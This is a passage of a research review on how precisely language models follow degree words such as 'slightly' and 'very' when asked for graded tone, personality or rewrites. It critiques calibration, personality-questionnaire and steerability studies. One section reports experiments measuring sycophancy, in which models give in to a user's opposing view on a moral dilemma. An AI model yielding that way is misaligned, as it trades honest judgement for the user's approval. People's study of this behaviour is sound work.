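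The fixed list is also a poor test of ordinary degree words. Nobody would use the negated half in a real request, and the paper has no separate results for the other half. A fairer list might have run from "not at all" to "extremely" without the awkward negations. Zhou and colleagues also don't report a correlation or a gain, although they define good control as a correlation between the requested level and the intensity. The errors alone don't show whether the fixed list compressed GPT-4's range, shifted it or put some levels in the wrong order.

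GPT-4's spread was almost the same with the fixed list as with selected phrases for formality (1.03 and 1.07) and happiness (1.31 and 1.33), but the fixed list raised it for anger and clarity. So choosing better phrases mainly moves the averages closer to their targets, and much of the variation around them remains.

### Phrases that suit one model and not another

If the best phrases were the same for all models, somebody could find them once and publish them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave each model the phrases that worked best on the other five. The calibration error rose in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and attribute, fell in three and stayed the same in one. These are the averages over the five attributes:

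| Model | Own phrases | Phrases from the other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.32 | 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.65 | 1.92 |

GPT-4 loses the most when the models switch from their own phrases to ones fitted to other models. It is clearly the best of the six with its own phrases, but falls behind the two smaller Llama models with borrowed ones, even excluding conciseness. Much of GPT-4's lead therefore came from using phrases fitted to it. The two smaller Llamas lose the least, perhaps because two of the five models that supplied their phrases were also Llamas.

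This result is probably the paper's most useful one for people who write prompts today. Phrases that give well-spaced levels on one model may give uneven ones after the provider replaces it with a newer model. The size of the loss will differ for current models, but prompt writers can measure it the same way, by generating a few texts at each level and comparing them.

### What the paper says about model size

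Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves on whether larger models do better. They conclude that size "may negatively affect" control, but as evidence they cite a calibration error that decreases steadily from Llama 2 7B to 13B to 70B for most attributes, and a lower error means better control.

Their results support neither statement:

| Attribute | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
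| Anger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Happiness | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Formality | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Clarity | 1.55 | 1.63 | 0.70 |
| Conciseness | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

The error does not fall steadily with model size for any attribute, and it rises steadily only for anger. The smallest model has the lowest error on two attributes, the largest on two, and the middle one on the fifth. Three models from one family are not enough to settle whether size affects the error.

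The claim that GPT-4 is significantly better than the others on all attributes is also too strong. Two of the Llama models have a lower calibration error for happiness, as does Llama 2 70B for conciseness. The evaluation may also have favoured GPT-4, which made the comparisons behind the ratings, while GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions and judged whether replies were on topic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias for relevance, where GPT-4 scored at least 0.99 on every attribute, but a model might also be better at recognising degrees of anger in its own style of writing. The researchers also tried changing the internal activations of three of the open models, which worked no better than prompting.

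### One phrase on many topics

Mean-STD is the paper's closest measure of whether one phrase gives the same strength on every topic. Neighbouring targets are one level apart, so a standard deviation above 1 means the texts at one level vary by more than the distance to the next.

The spread exceeded 1 for 22 of the 30 combinations of model and attribute, even though the selection favoured phrases with a low spread. The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 2 13B, which had the lowest spread of the six models on anger, happiness and formality. Each percentage is the chance that a random text from one level is rated higher than a random one from the level below, assuming normally distributed ratings and averages exactly on target. A higher conciseness rating here means fewer words.

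| Attribute | GPT-4 spread | Chance | Llama 2 13B spread | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.03 | 75% | 0.68 | 85% |
| Happiness | 1.33 | 70% | 0.82 | 81% |
| Formality | 1.07 | 75% | 0.90 | 78% |
| Clarity | 1.06 | 75% | 1.47 | 68% |
| Conciseness | 3.41 | 58% | 2.68 | 60% |

For a human reader, the chance would be lower still, because readers don't always agree with the ratings. Combining both sources of error gives roughly 66% for GPT-4's anger, compared with 69% for a model that always hits its target. At least for anger, readers' limited ability to tell such texts apart is therefore a bigger obstacle than the spread. For conciseness, the spread is the bigger obstacle, because anyone can count words, but GPT-4's replies at one level varied by more than three times the gap between levels.

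These conclusions depend on the unit. If the figures are in hundreds of Elo points, GPT-4's spread for anger is 103 points, less than the 140-point gap, and the 75% in the table becomes about 83%.

It is also uncertain how much of the spread comes from the topics. Zhou and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the same question, so their figure combines differences between questions with random variation between replies. An experimenter could separate the two by asking each question several times at each level, for example ten. If all ten replies about existentialism are harder to follow than the ten about how computers work at the same level, the topic is responsible for the difference.

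Some of the variation may be what users want. In a "very angry" reply, most people would probably put more anger into a complaint about a refund that never came than into one about a spoiled film. Mean-STD counts that difference as an error. The paper doesn't compare the models' variation with how people write or rate replies to the same questions, so it can't show how much variation is reasonable.

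Tabach's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest other evidence that one degree word can have different strengths, although it varied the starting share of time rather than the topic. Across all ten starting shares, the share accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranks of the model's answers, and the degree word for 8%. (The two figures come from separate tests, so they aren't parts of one total.) When the starting share was 25% or less, the word accounted for 65% and the share for 12.5%. Since the answers were numbers, the same may not hold for the anger or formality of a text.

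### Five levels on newer open models

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, ran a related test on three newer models, Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. They asked for levels 0 to 4 of six attributes in three tasks with 75 samples each: writing arguments, continuing stories and describing structured data. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts for each sample in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and the requested levels. With five texts, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

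The results for formality and clarity were very different:

| Attribute and model | Arguments | Stories | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Formality, Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Formality, Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Clarity, Llama 3.2 11B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Clarity, Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Clarity, Qwen3 14B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

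Gemma and Qwen put the five levels of formality almost perfectly in order. Results for clarity depended heavily on the task, and for Llama's arguments the requested level had no relation to the ranking. The correlations for clarity also varied a lot between samples of the same task, with a standard deviation of 0.61 for Gemma's descriptions of data. This may be because models have learned to write clearly whatever the prompt asks for, which would make the lower levels all look similar.

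This test can't show whether level 3 is equally formal on two topics, because GPT-4.1 only compared texts written for the same sample. A model could write every argument more formally than every story and still get a perfect score. The older ratings are more informative here because they use one scale for texts on different questions.

Labroo and colleagues also asked for two attributes at once, which usually made the outputs match the requested order of intensity less closely. When a story prompt also set a level of politeness, Gemma's correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35, while Qwen's fell only from 0.89 to 0.74. A request for a "very clear and slightly polite" reply may therefore be harder to follow than either request alone, at least for models of this size.

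In a smaller test, *SENSESHIFT* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, write positive, negative and neutral story endings, with and without "very" in the prompt. Adding "very" made little difference to the sentiment scores. The endings leaned towards the positive, even when the prompt asked for negative ones, and rarely reached either extreme. The scorer, VADER, relies largely on a list of emotional words, so it could miss an ending that is bleak because of what happens in it. The test also served to motivate the paper's own method, which doesn't depend on prompts alone.

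Other tests since 2024 include *SAC* (2025), which uses five levels of personality traits, and the experiments described earlier in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* and by Kim and Khalid. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the ten-level test on this year's leading models, so it is unknown whether each model still needs its own set of phrases.

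## Nine levels of personality, from "extremely" introverted to "extremely" extraverted

Zhou and colleagues' fixed list of degree words may have worked badly because its lower half consisted of phrases such as "a little bit not". Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) avoided such phrases in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by using pairs of opposite adjectives, so a low level of extraversion becomes "very introverted". With nine levels built this way, the rank correlation between the requested level and a model's score on a personality questionnaire reached 0.98. This is probably the strongest evidence that degree words can work, but it concerns the answers that models choose. The evidence about what they write is weaker.

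The paper first appeared in 2023 and was later extended to newer models, the latest being GPT-4o from 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 under the title *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

### The nine phrases and a full prompt

The attributes are the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) and openness to experience. For each trait, the researchers collected adjectives for its low and high ends, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Most of the 104 adjectives came from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, and a specialist in psychological testing added the rest. The degree words came from the answer scales of ordinary questionnaires.

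For "silent" and "talkative", the nine levels are: extremely silent, very silent, silent, a bit silent, neither silent nor talkative, a bit talkative, talkative, very talkative and extremely talkative. A prompt applies the same degree word to several adjectives for the trait and adds a short biography. At level 2 of extraversion, it could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening | For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: |
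| Biography | I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling. I like to bake pies. |
| Requested level | I'm very introverted, very unenergetic, very silent, very timid, very inactive, very unassertive, and very unadventurous. |
| Statement | Evaluating the statement, "I am the life of the party", |
| Question | please rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Options | From "very inaccurate" (1) through "neither accurate nor inaccurate" (3) to "very accurate" (5) |

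The degree word appears seven times in this prompt and twelve times in the paper's example for openness. Few users would repeat a degree word this often, and a request with a single "very" may have a weaker effect.

Five traits at nine levels with 50 biographies make 2,250 descriptions. The researchers combined each description with each of the 300 statements in a standard questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, which gave 675,000 answers per model. They presented each statement separately and recorded which of the five answer options the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than having it write an answer. A trait's score is the average over its 60 statements, so it can take many values between 1 and 5 even though each answer has only five options.

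### Scores at the lowest and highest levels

Serapio-García and colleagues ran this test on 12 models. The table shows averages over the five traits. The researchers published medians only for levels 1 and 9, so the last column shows the gain between those two levels, with the nine levels spaced evenly from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rank correlation | Median at level 1 | Median at level 9 | Gain between the ends |
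|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 1.17 | 4.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 1.14 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.98 | 1.40 | 4.55 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 0.79 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 1.46 | 4.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 1.27 | 4.22 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 1.57 | 4.31 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 1.71 | 4.27 | 0.64 |
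| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 1.64 | 4.10 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.00 | 4.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 2.05 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 or more | 2.52 | 3.30 | 0.19 |

The paper's appendix describes medians in the low 1.10s at the lowest level and from 4.22 to 4.78 at the highest. That upper range fits only Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a Google model, but its medians at the lowest level run from 1.15 for extraversion to 1.59 for conscientiousness. The best models came closer than this to both ends of the scale. GPT-4o's median for extraversion went from 1.02 to 4.90, nearly the whole scale.

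The gain varied far more between models than the correlation did. Flan-PaLM 8B and Llama 2-Chat 70B had almost the same correlation, but the Llama model's scores covered a range more than 1.5 times as wide. Mistral 7B usually put the levels in the right order, but its scores stayed near the middle of the scale. A high correlation can also hide a problem with a single trait. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation for openness was 0.97, but the median score at "extremely" high openness was only 3.38, just above the midpoint.

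In 11 of the 12 models, "extremely" neurotic prompts produced a lower median than "extremely" extraverted ones, which may be an early sign of the weak emotional output that other experiments found in text. But an extremely neurotic person would probably not choose the top option for all 60 statements, so a median of 4.6 isn't clearly too low.

When prompts targeted other traits in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the median for openness stayed near 3.00, but conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat. Models also had more difficulty following requests for several traits at once. When the prompts set all five traits to "extremely" low or high together, the average distance between the low and high medians fell from 3.54 to 2.52 points for GPT-4o and from 3.14 to 1.33 for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

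### How much neighbouring levels overlap

For someone choosing between "a bit" and "very", the middle levels matter more than the ends, but the paper has less information about them. It shows the distributions for all nine levels in only one model, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, where the scores shift upwards with each level. It doesn't quantify the overlap between neighbouring levels in any model.

The correlations allow an estimate. With nine equally common levels, the expected rank correlation is approximately

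ρ = Σ (j − i) · (P_ij − ½) / 60.4

where the sum runs over all 36 pairs of levels with i below j, and P_ij is the chance that a score from level j is higher than one from level i. (The formula assumes that exact ties between scores are rare.) Five invented models show what different correlations could mean:

| Invented model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ignores degree words and reacts only to "silent", "talkative" or "neither" | 0.83 |
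| Treats "extremely" and "very" alike, and "a bit" like no degree word | 0.96 |
| Nine evenly spaced levels, neighbours in the right order 82% of the time | 0.96 |
| Nine evenly spaced levels, neighbours in the right order 90% of the time | 0.98 |
| Nine levels with no overlap | 0.99 |

A model can therefore reach a correlation of 0.83 without reacting to degree words, because much of the nine-level scale comes from swapping one adjective for its opposite. Serapio-García and colleagues call a correlation "very strong" from 0.80, which is too low to show that the degree words matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.87, is only slightly above what the adjectives alone could produce, and Llama 2-Chat 7B is below it.

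The best models are well above it, so they must be reacting to the degree words. But a correlation of 0.96 could come from nine overlapping levels or from only five distinct kinds of answer. If the levels are evenly spaced, scores for neighbouring levels would be in the right order about 90% of the time for Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, 85% for GPT-4o, 78% for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 71% for Mixtral. These estimates show roughly how the overlap differs between models, but not whether a particular pair, such as "very" and "extremely", has merged.

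The data are public, so anyone could check this. The most useful figure would be the correlation within levels 6 to 9, where the adjectives stay the same and only the degree word changes.

### Why a graded answer is easier than graded writing

Both the prompt and the questionnaire's answer options contain degree words. Given "I'm extremely talkative" and then a statement about being talkative, a model needs only to match "extremely" with "very accurate". This doesn't require information about how an extremely talkative person writes, or how that differs from a very talkative person's writing. Averaging over 60 statements also removes much of the random variation, whereas a request for an email produces a single text.

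Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that questionnaires might flatter the models, and tested writing as well. They gave the same 2,250 descriptions to the largest model from each family and asked for Facebook status updates about topics such as work, family and friends. For three of the models, they requested 20 updates per prompt and repeated this 25 times, for a target of 1.125 million updates per model. For Flan-PaLM 540B they requested 100 per prompt. A trained scorer called Apply Magic Sauce, which had learned from people's real status updates, then estimated the personality of the supposed writer. These are the rank correlations between the requested level and the scorer's estimate:

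| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The requests clearly changed the text. But most of these correlations are no higher than the 0.83 that a model could reach while ignoring degree words, and the highest, 0.89, is not much higher. The scorer's errors lower the correlations, so the models may have followed the degree words better than the table suggests. Still, the table is good evidence only that the models can write like a talkative person or a silent one, and weak evidence that they can write nine degrees of talkativeness.

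Two features of the test probably raised the correlations. The scorer based its estimate for each prompt on up to 500 status updates, so results for a single update would be noisier. The models could also copy adjectives from the prompt. The researchers expected this to be rare in status updates, but one of their own examples for high openness includes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is one of the adjectives that mark high openness. A scorer that relies on vocabulary would estimate higher openness because of the copied word. Another example, for extremely low agreeableness, mostly repeats that the writer hates people, which is closer to a stereotype than to a believable disagreeable person.

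The paper also reports the correlation between questionnaire scores and the scores for the updates, which averaged 0.67 across models, against 0.38 in earlier research on people. The prompts pushed the models from one extreme of each trait to the other, while most people are somewhere in between. A wider range produces a higher correlation even when the underlying link is no stronger, so the difference doesn't mean that the questionnaire predicts models' writing better than people's.

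Researchers also dispute whether such questionnaires suit language models at all. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the questionnaires describe models appropriately and capture differences between them. The dispute matters less for graded instructions, where the question is whether the output changes with the request, which it can do even if the model has no personality of its own.

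### Open answers that are still self-descriptions

To test language more directly, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the multiple-choice statements with 44 open questions in *LMLPA*. They used the same kind of prompt with five levels, with "very" and "a bit" on either side of "neither". GPT-4-Turbo, a commercial model from 2023, answered the questions as 250 different characters and also rated the answers from 1 to 5. In a check on 44 answers, its ratings correlated with those of three human raters at between 0.83 and 0.88.

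One reason for the change was that the order of the options affects multiple-choice answers. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the scale of a standard questionnaire, GPT-4-Turbo changed its answer to 16 of 44 statements, and agreement between the two orders was 0.40 on an index where 1 is perfect. Their own system did clearly better, with agreement of 0.73 when they reversed the list of frequency words in the answering prompt. They also report 0.88, but that comparison is less fair because they reversed the rating scale and did not change the answering prompt.

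This problem doesn't necessarily undermine the nine-level result. Serapio-García's team varied the wording around the statements and found that the questionnaire scores held up. A constant preference for one option would also shift the scores at every level without changing their order.

Within each trait, the scores for GPT-4-Turbo's answers to the open questions tended to rise and fall together across the 250 characters, with internal consistency between 0.87 and 0.94, so the requested personality had a fairly coherent effect on the answers. Internal consistency cannot show whether "a bit" produced a mild score and "very" a strong one, because it would also be high for a model that jumped from one extreme to the other.

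The open questions also test the model's writing less than they appear to. One asks to what extent the model uses exclamation points or expresses strong positive emotions. The model can answer "always" in a sentence without an exclamation point or any emotion, and the rater will probably still give it a high score for extraversion. The prompt also required each answer to contain "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", which makes the format much like multiple choice.

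### Texts that stay agreeable when the prompt asks for the opposite

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) tests writing more directly. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku to answer questions about preferences and opinions in at most five sentences. The prompt gave one trait a score from 1 to 5, described what low and high scores mean, and told the model not to mention its personality. GPT-4o then judged the trait level in each text, and eight human annotators rated 288 of the texts to check its judgements.

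All four models managed openness fairly well, but on other traits they tended to drift towards one end:

- **Agreeableness.** Several models wrote highly agreeable texts when the prompt asked for low agreeableness. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a strong tendency to do this and GPT-4o a moderate one.
- **Extraversion.** GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote highly extraverted texts in almost half of the cases, even when the prompt asked for low extraversion. Claude 3 Haiku tended towards low extraversion whatever the prompt said.
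- **Neuroticism.** Most models wrote calm texts even when the prompt asked for high neuroticism, and nearly half of the texts had no detectable sign of the trait.

The models also did badly when asked for a middle score. When a model leaned towards one end of a trait, its middle-level texts often leaned the same way. Molchanova and colleagues conclude that asking for a low or a high score makes more sense than asking for finer degrees. They suggest that the models default to the role of a helpful assistant, who should be agreeable and calm. This plausibly explains the results for agreeableness and neuroticism, but not why GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku leaned in opposite directions on extraversion.

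The agreeableness result is more trustworthy than the neuroticism result. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4o's judgements differed from the average human rating by 0.54 points for agreeableness but by 1.77 for neuroticism. An error that large could make a correct text look like a failure. The human annotators also agreed less about neuroticism than about any other trait.

These results can be consistent with the status updates, where GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.89 for agreeableness, because GPT-4o could write more agreeably than requested at every level and still get the order right. The prompts also differed. A row of adjectives such as "extremely unkind, extremely selfish" gives a model much more information about what to write than a score of 1 does, and status updates leave more room for rudeness than a short answer to a question. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't isolate the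 effect of writing as opposed to choosing answers.

Molchanova and colleagues also gave their four models a questionnaire, but only asked for low and high levels. They report in the results section that no model was consistent across traits, yet they conclude that the models generally did well on the questionnaire and worse in writing. This inconsistency makes the claimed gap between answers and writing hard to judge.

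### Describing oneself as agreeable and acting agreeably

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in other tasks. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Some prompts described an agreeable character, using three formats, one of which followed Serapio-García's method. Others used a default description.

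The researchers tested whether the agreeable character changed behaviour by measuring sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. A model first answered a moral dilemma on its own. The researchers then gave it the same dilemma with a user's opposing view and recorded whether it switched sides. Studies of people link agreeableness to this kind of conformity.

The researchers could easily tell from a model's self-reported agreeableness which prompt it had received. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable prompt by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the format. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Similarly, in a second experiment, giving models a character with strong self-control changed their self-descriptions but had no reliable effect on how many risks they took in a card game.

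Even when models were not told to play a character, their self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models tended to do better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, matching the human direction in 82% of cases.

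Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts change how models describe themselves without changing how they act. The evidence for agreeableness is weaker than it appears, because sycophancy is only one possible consequence of the trait. A kind and cooperative person can hold firm on a moral question, so a model that writes warmly but keeps its answer has arguably followed the instruction. The prompts also either included the character or left it out, so the results don't show whether "a bit agreeable" and "extremely agreeable" would lead to different choices.

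The experiment did not measure writing style either. A requested personality could affect tone much more than decisions, and the status updates suggest it does affect tone. That may be enough for someone who wants a slightly warmer email, but someone who sets up a "very cautious" assistant to manage money should test how it manages it, because its answers to a questionnaire about caution would reveal little.

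## "Slightly" and "much" in text rewriting

People often want to change an existing text by a certain amount, as in "make this slightly more formal". Because the starting text is known, an experimenter can measure how far each rewrite moved from it and in which direction. Chang and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) built their test around such requests. They found that larger models get closer to the size of the requested change but still change the wrong mix of qualities. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, are from spring 2025.

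### Four attributes on one scale

The test scores four attributes by formula. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which depends only on parts of speech:

formality = (N − V + 100) / 2

N is the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and V is the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The third attribute, word variety, is the average number of words before a text becomes too repetitive, and the fourth is length in words.

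To put the attributes on one scale, Chang and colleagues scored 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, and stretched the middle 95% of each attribute to run from 0 to 1. Here are their cut-offs for "slightly" (under 0.2) and "much" (over 0.5) in ordinary units:

| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | "Slightly" | "Much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | under 2.0 | over 5.1 |
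| Formality (points) | 40.4 | 69.1 | under 5.7 | over 14.4 |
| Word variety (words) | 44.8 | 128.5 | under 16.7 | over 41.9 |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 | under 286 | over 716 |

The main test has 2,048 requests, 32 for each of 64 texts. Each request asks for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three of the four attributes, for example "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". The prompt also states that the model "MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text", even if the result sounds awkward.

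Some of the scale's length targets are odd. If a user asks for a 100-word email to be made "longer", with no degree word, the model should add between 286 and 716 words. Doubling the email would fall well short of that, although it would probably satisfy most users.

### Splitting the error in two

Each text is a point with one coordinate per attribute. Call the source s, the target t and the model's output o. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between target and output:

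steering error = ‖t − o‖

Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing from s to t, then

miscalibration = |(t − o) · u| / ‖t − s‖

side effects = ‖(t − o) − ((t − o) · u) u‖ / ‖o − s‖

Miscalibration is the error in the size of the change, as a share of the size requested. The side-effect score, which the paper calls orthogonality, is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. It is 0 if the actual change is exactly along the requested line and 1 if it is at right angles to it.

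One of the examples in the paper's appendix has real numbers for two attributes. The source is a news article about a talent-show judge, and the prompt asks for a "much more informal" version. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, copied the article unchanged. A version of the model with extra training, described below, did rewrite it:

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.703 | 0.568 |
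| Target | 0.703 | 0.004 |
| Rewrite | 0.970 | 0.000 |

The paper doesn't print the target, but it follows from the copy's steering error of 0.564. The rewrite comes within 0.004 of the requested formality, so its miscalibration is 0.004 / 0.564, or about 0.01. But reading difficulty rose by 0.267 when it should have stayed the same. The text moved √(0.267² + 0.568²) = 0.628 in total, which gives a side-effect score of 0.267 / 0.628, or about 0.43. The rewrite's steering error is 0.267.

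An unchanged copy of the text has a miscalibration of 1, because it makes none of the requested change. But it also has no side effects, so a model can get a perfect side-effect score by copying its input.

The "side effects" score also covers requested changes made in the wrong proportions. Suppose a prompt asks for three attributes to rise by 0.3 each, and the model raises one by 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged. Its side-effect score is 0.816, even though it changed nothing outside the request, and its miscalibration is 0.667. Both numbers match medians that Chang and colleagues report for small Llama models. The match may be a coincidence, since other combinations of changes give the same values, but it suggests that a typical reply may have carried out only part of the request.

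A smaller test measured only reading difficulty and formality, and some of its prompts asked for changes to both. Llama 3.1 8B still had average side-effect scores of 0.22 to 0.33 on those prompts, even though the request covered both attributes. High side-effect scores in the main test are therefore good evidence that models change attributes in the wrong proportions, but weaker evidence that they change attributes the prompt didn't mention.

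### Larger models move further but not straighter

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random. A more useful baseline is a model that returns every text unchanged, whose error would equal the size of the requested change, estimated from the sampling rules at roughly 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the two models reduced the error by only about a third.

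Miscalibration fell with size, from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, and then to 0.353 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Side effects fell much less, from 0.816 for Llama 3 8B to 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest of any model tested. A score of 0.718 corresponds to a 46-degree angle between the requested change and the change the model made. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families followed the same pattern.

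It may seem strange that the steering error barely improved when both of its parts did. The reason is that the two parts have different denominators. In this invented example, a prompt asks for a change of 0.4 and two models both move at 45 degrees to it:

| Distance moved | Miscalibration | Side effects | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

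The model that makes larger changes gets much closer to the requested amount of change, but it also alters other attributes more, so it ends up no closer to the target. Something similar probably happened as the Llama models got larger.

Chang and colleagues concede that their cut-offs cause some of the miscalibration. The cut-off for "slightly" is at least plausible, since the American survey respondents put the word at 18 out of 100, though they were rating an amount rather than a change.

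The concession should also cover side effects. If a model takes "longer" to mean 100 extra words and "more formal" to mean 8 extra points, it moves 0.07 on one attribute and 0.28 on the other. The researchers' scale treats this as a change in the wrong direction, but it could reflect a different interpretation of how much "longer" means.

### Whether models overshoot or undershoot

The abstract of the 2025 preprint describes miscalibration as cases "where models overshoot requests". The published abstract omits this phrase, and the introduction mentions both too much and too little change. The results can't show whether models overshoot or undershoot, because the formula discards the sign of the error. A miscalibration of 0.35 could mean that a rewrite stopped 35% short or went 35% too far. The appendix has no table of signed errors either.

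Indirect evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B, at least, changes text less than requested. In the two-attribute test, Chang and colleagues found that the model copied the source in 135 of 1,024 cases (13.2%), making none of the requested change. Its texts were generally very close to the originals, with an average score of 0.864 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1. Miscalibration also fell when the researchers removed the warning not to change anything else, as one would expect if the warning had made the model change too little. A model could easily read "the other parts of the text" as the other passages and leave most of them alone.

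But the same model sometimes overshot badly. When asked to make a Reddit post "more formal", with no degree word, it raised formality by 0.79, although the request called for at most 0.5. The paper gives no good reason to assume that GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama models tend to either overshoot or undershoot.

### Harder to read but less formal

Texts that are hard to read are often also formal, and models seem to treat the two attributes as linked. When prompts asked Llama 3.3 70B to change reading difficulty but didn't mention formality, easy, informal texts tended to become both harder to read and more formal. The effect was weaker for texts that were already difficult. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, had already attributed poor control to such links between attributes.

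The link between reading difficulty and formality matters most when a prompt asks to move them in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.535 on these prompts, compared with 0.404 when the prompt moved both in the same direction. GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and Qwen3 32B also did worse when the directions were opposite.

The Reddit post, for example, begins "well this happened last night past midnight", and the prompt asks for a version that is more formal and easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B wrote, "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." Formality rose from 41.2 to 64.0, but so did the reading grade, from 6.0 to 13.2. Sentence length stayed about the same, but the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone adds about seven grades.

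Chang and colleagues argue that this link doesn't follow from the formulas. For example, replacing words with longer synonyms raises the reading grade without changing the parts of speech. That is true, but the two are still connected in English. Turning "we agreed" into "the agreement" raises formality by replacing a pronoun and a verb with an article and a noun, and it also adds a syllable. Human writers might find these requests harder too, but the study has no human rewrites for comparison.

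The researchers also checked whether models merely reproduce the correlations in the source texts. They used a regression to remove the effects of the source and the instruction from Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, then examined the remaining correlations. Many had the opposite sign to those in the sources. This suggests that the model adds correlations of its own, though the analysis was small and covered only one model.

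### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Chang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model to propose edits before rewriting, added concrete advice such as "reduce the use of contractions", and stated the levels on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of these methods slightly reduced errors in the size of the change. Adding concrete advice and removing the warning together lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the same as the 70B version with the ordinary prompt. Side effects remained high under every prompt.

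*Best-of-N sampling* helped more. The model writes N versions of a text and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, the median error of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single version. The small model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does.

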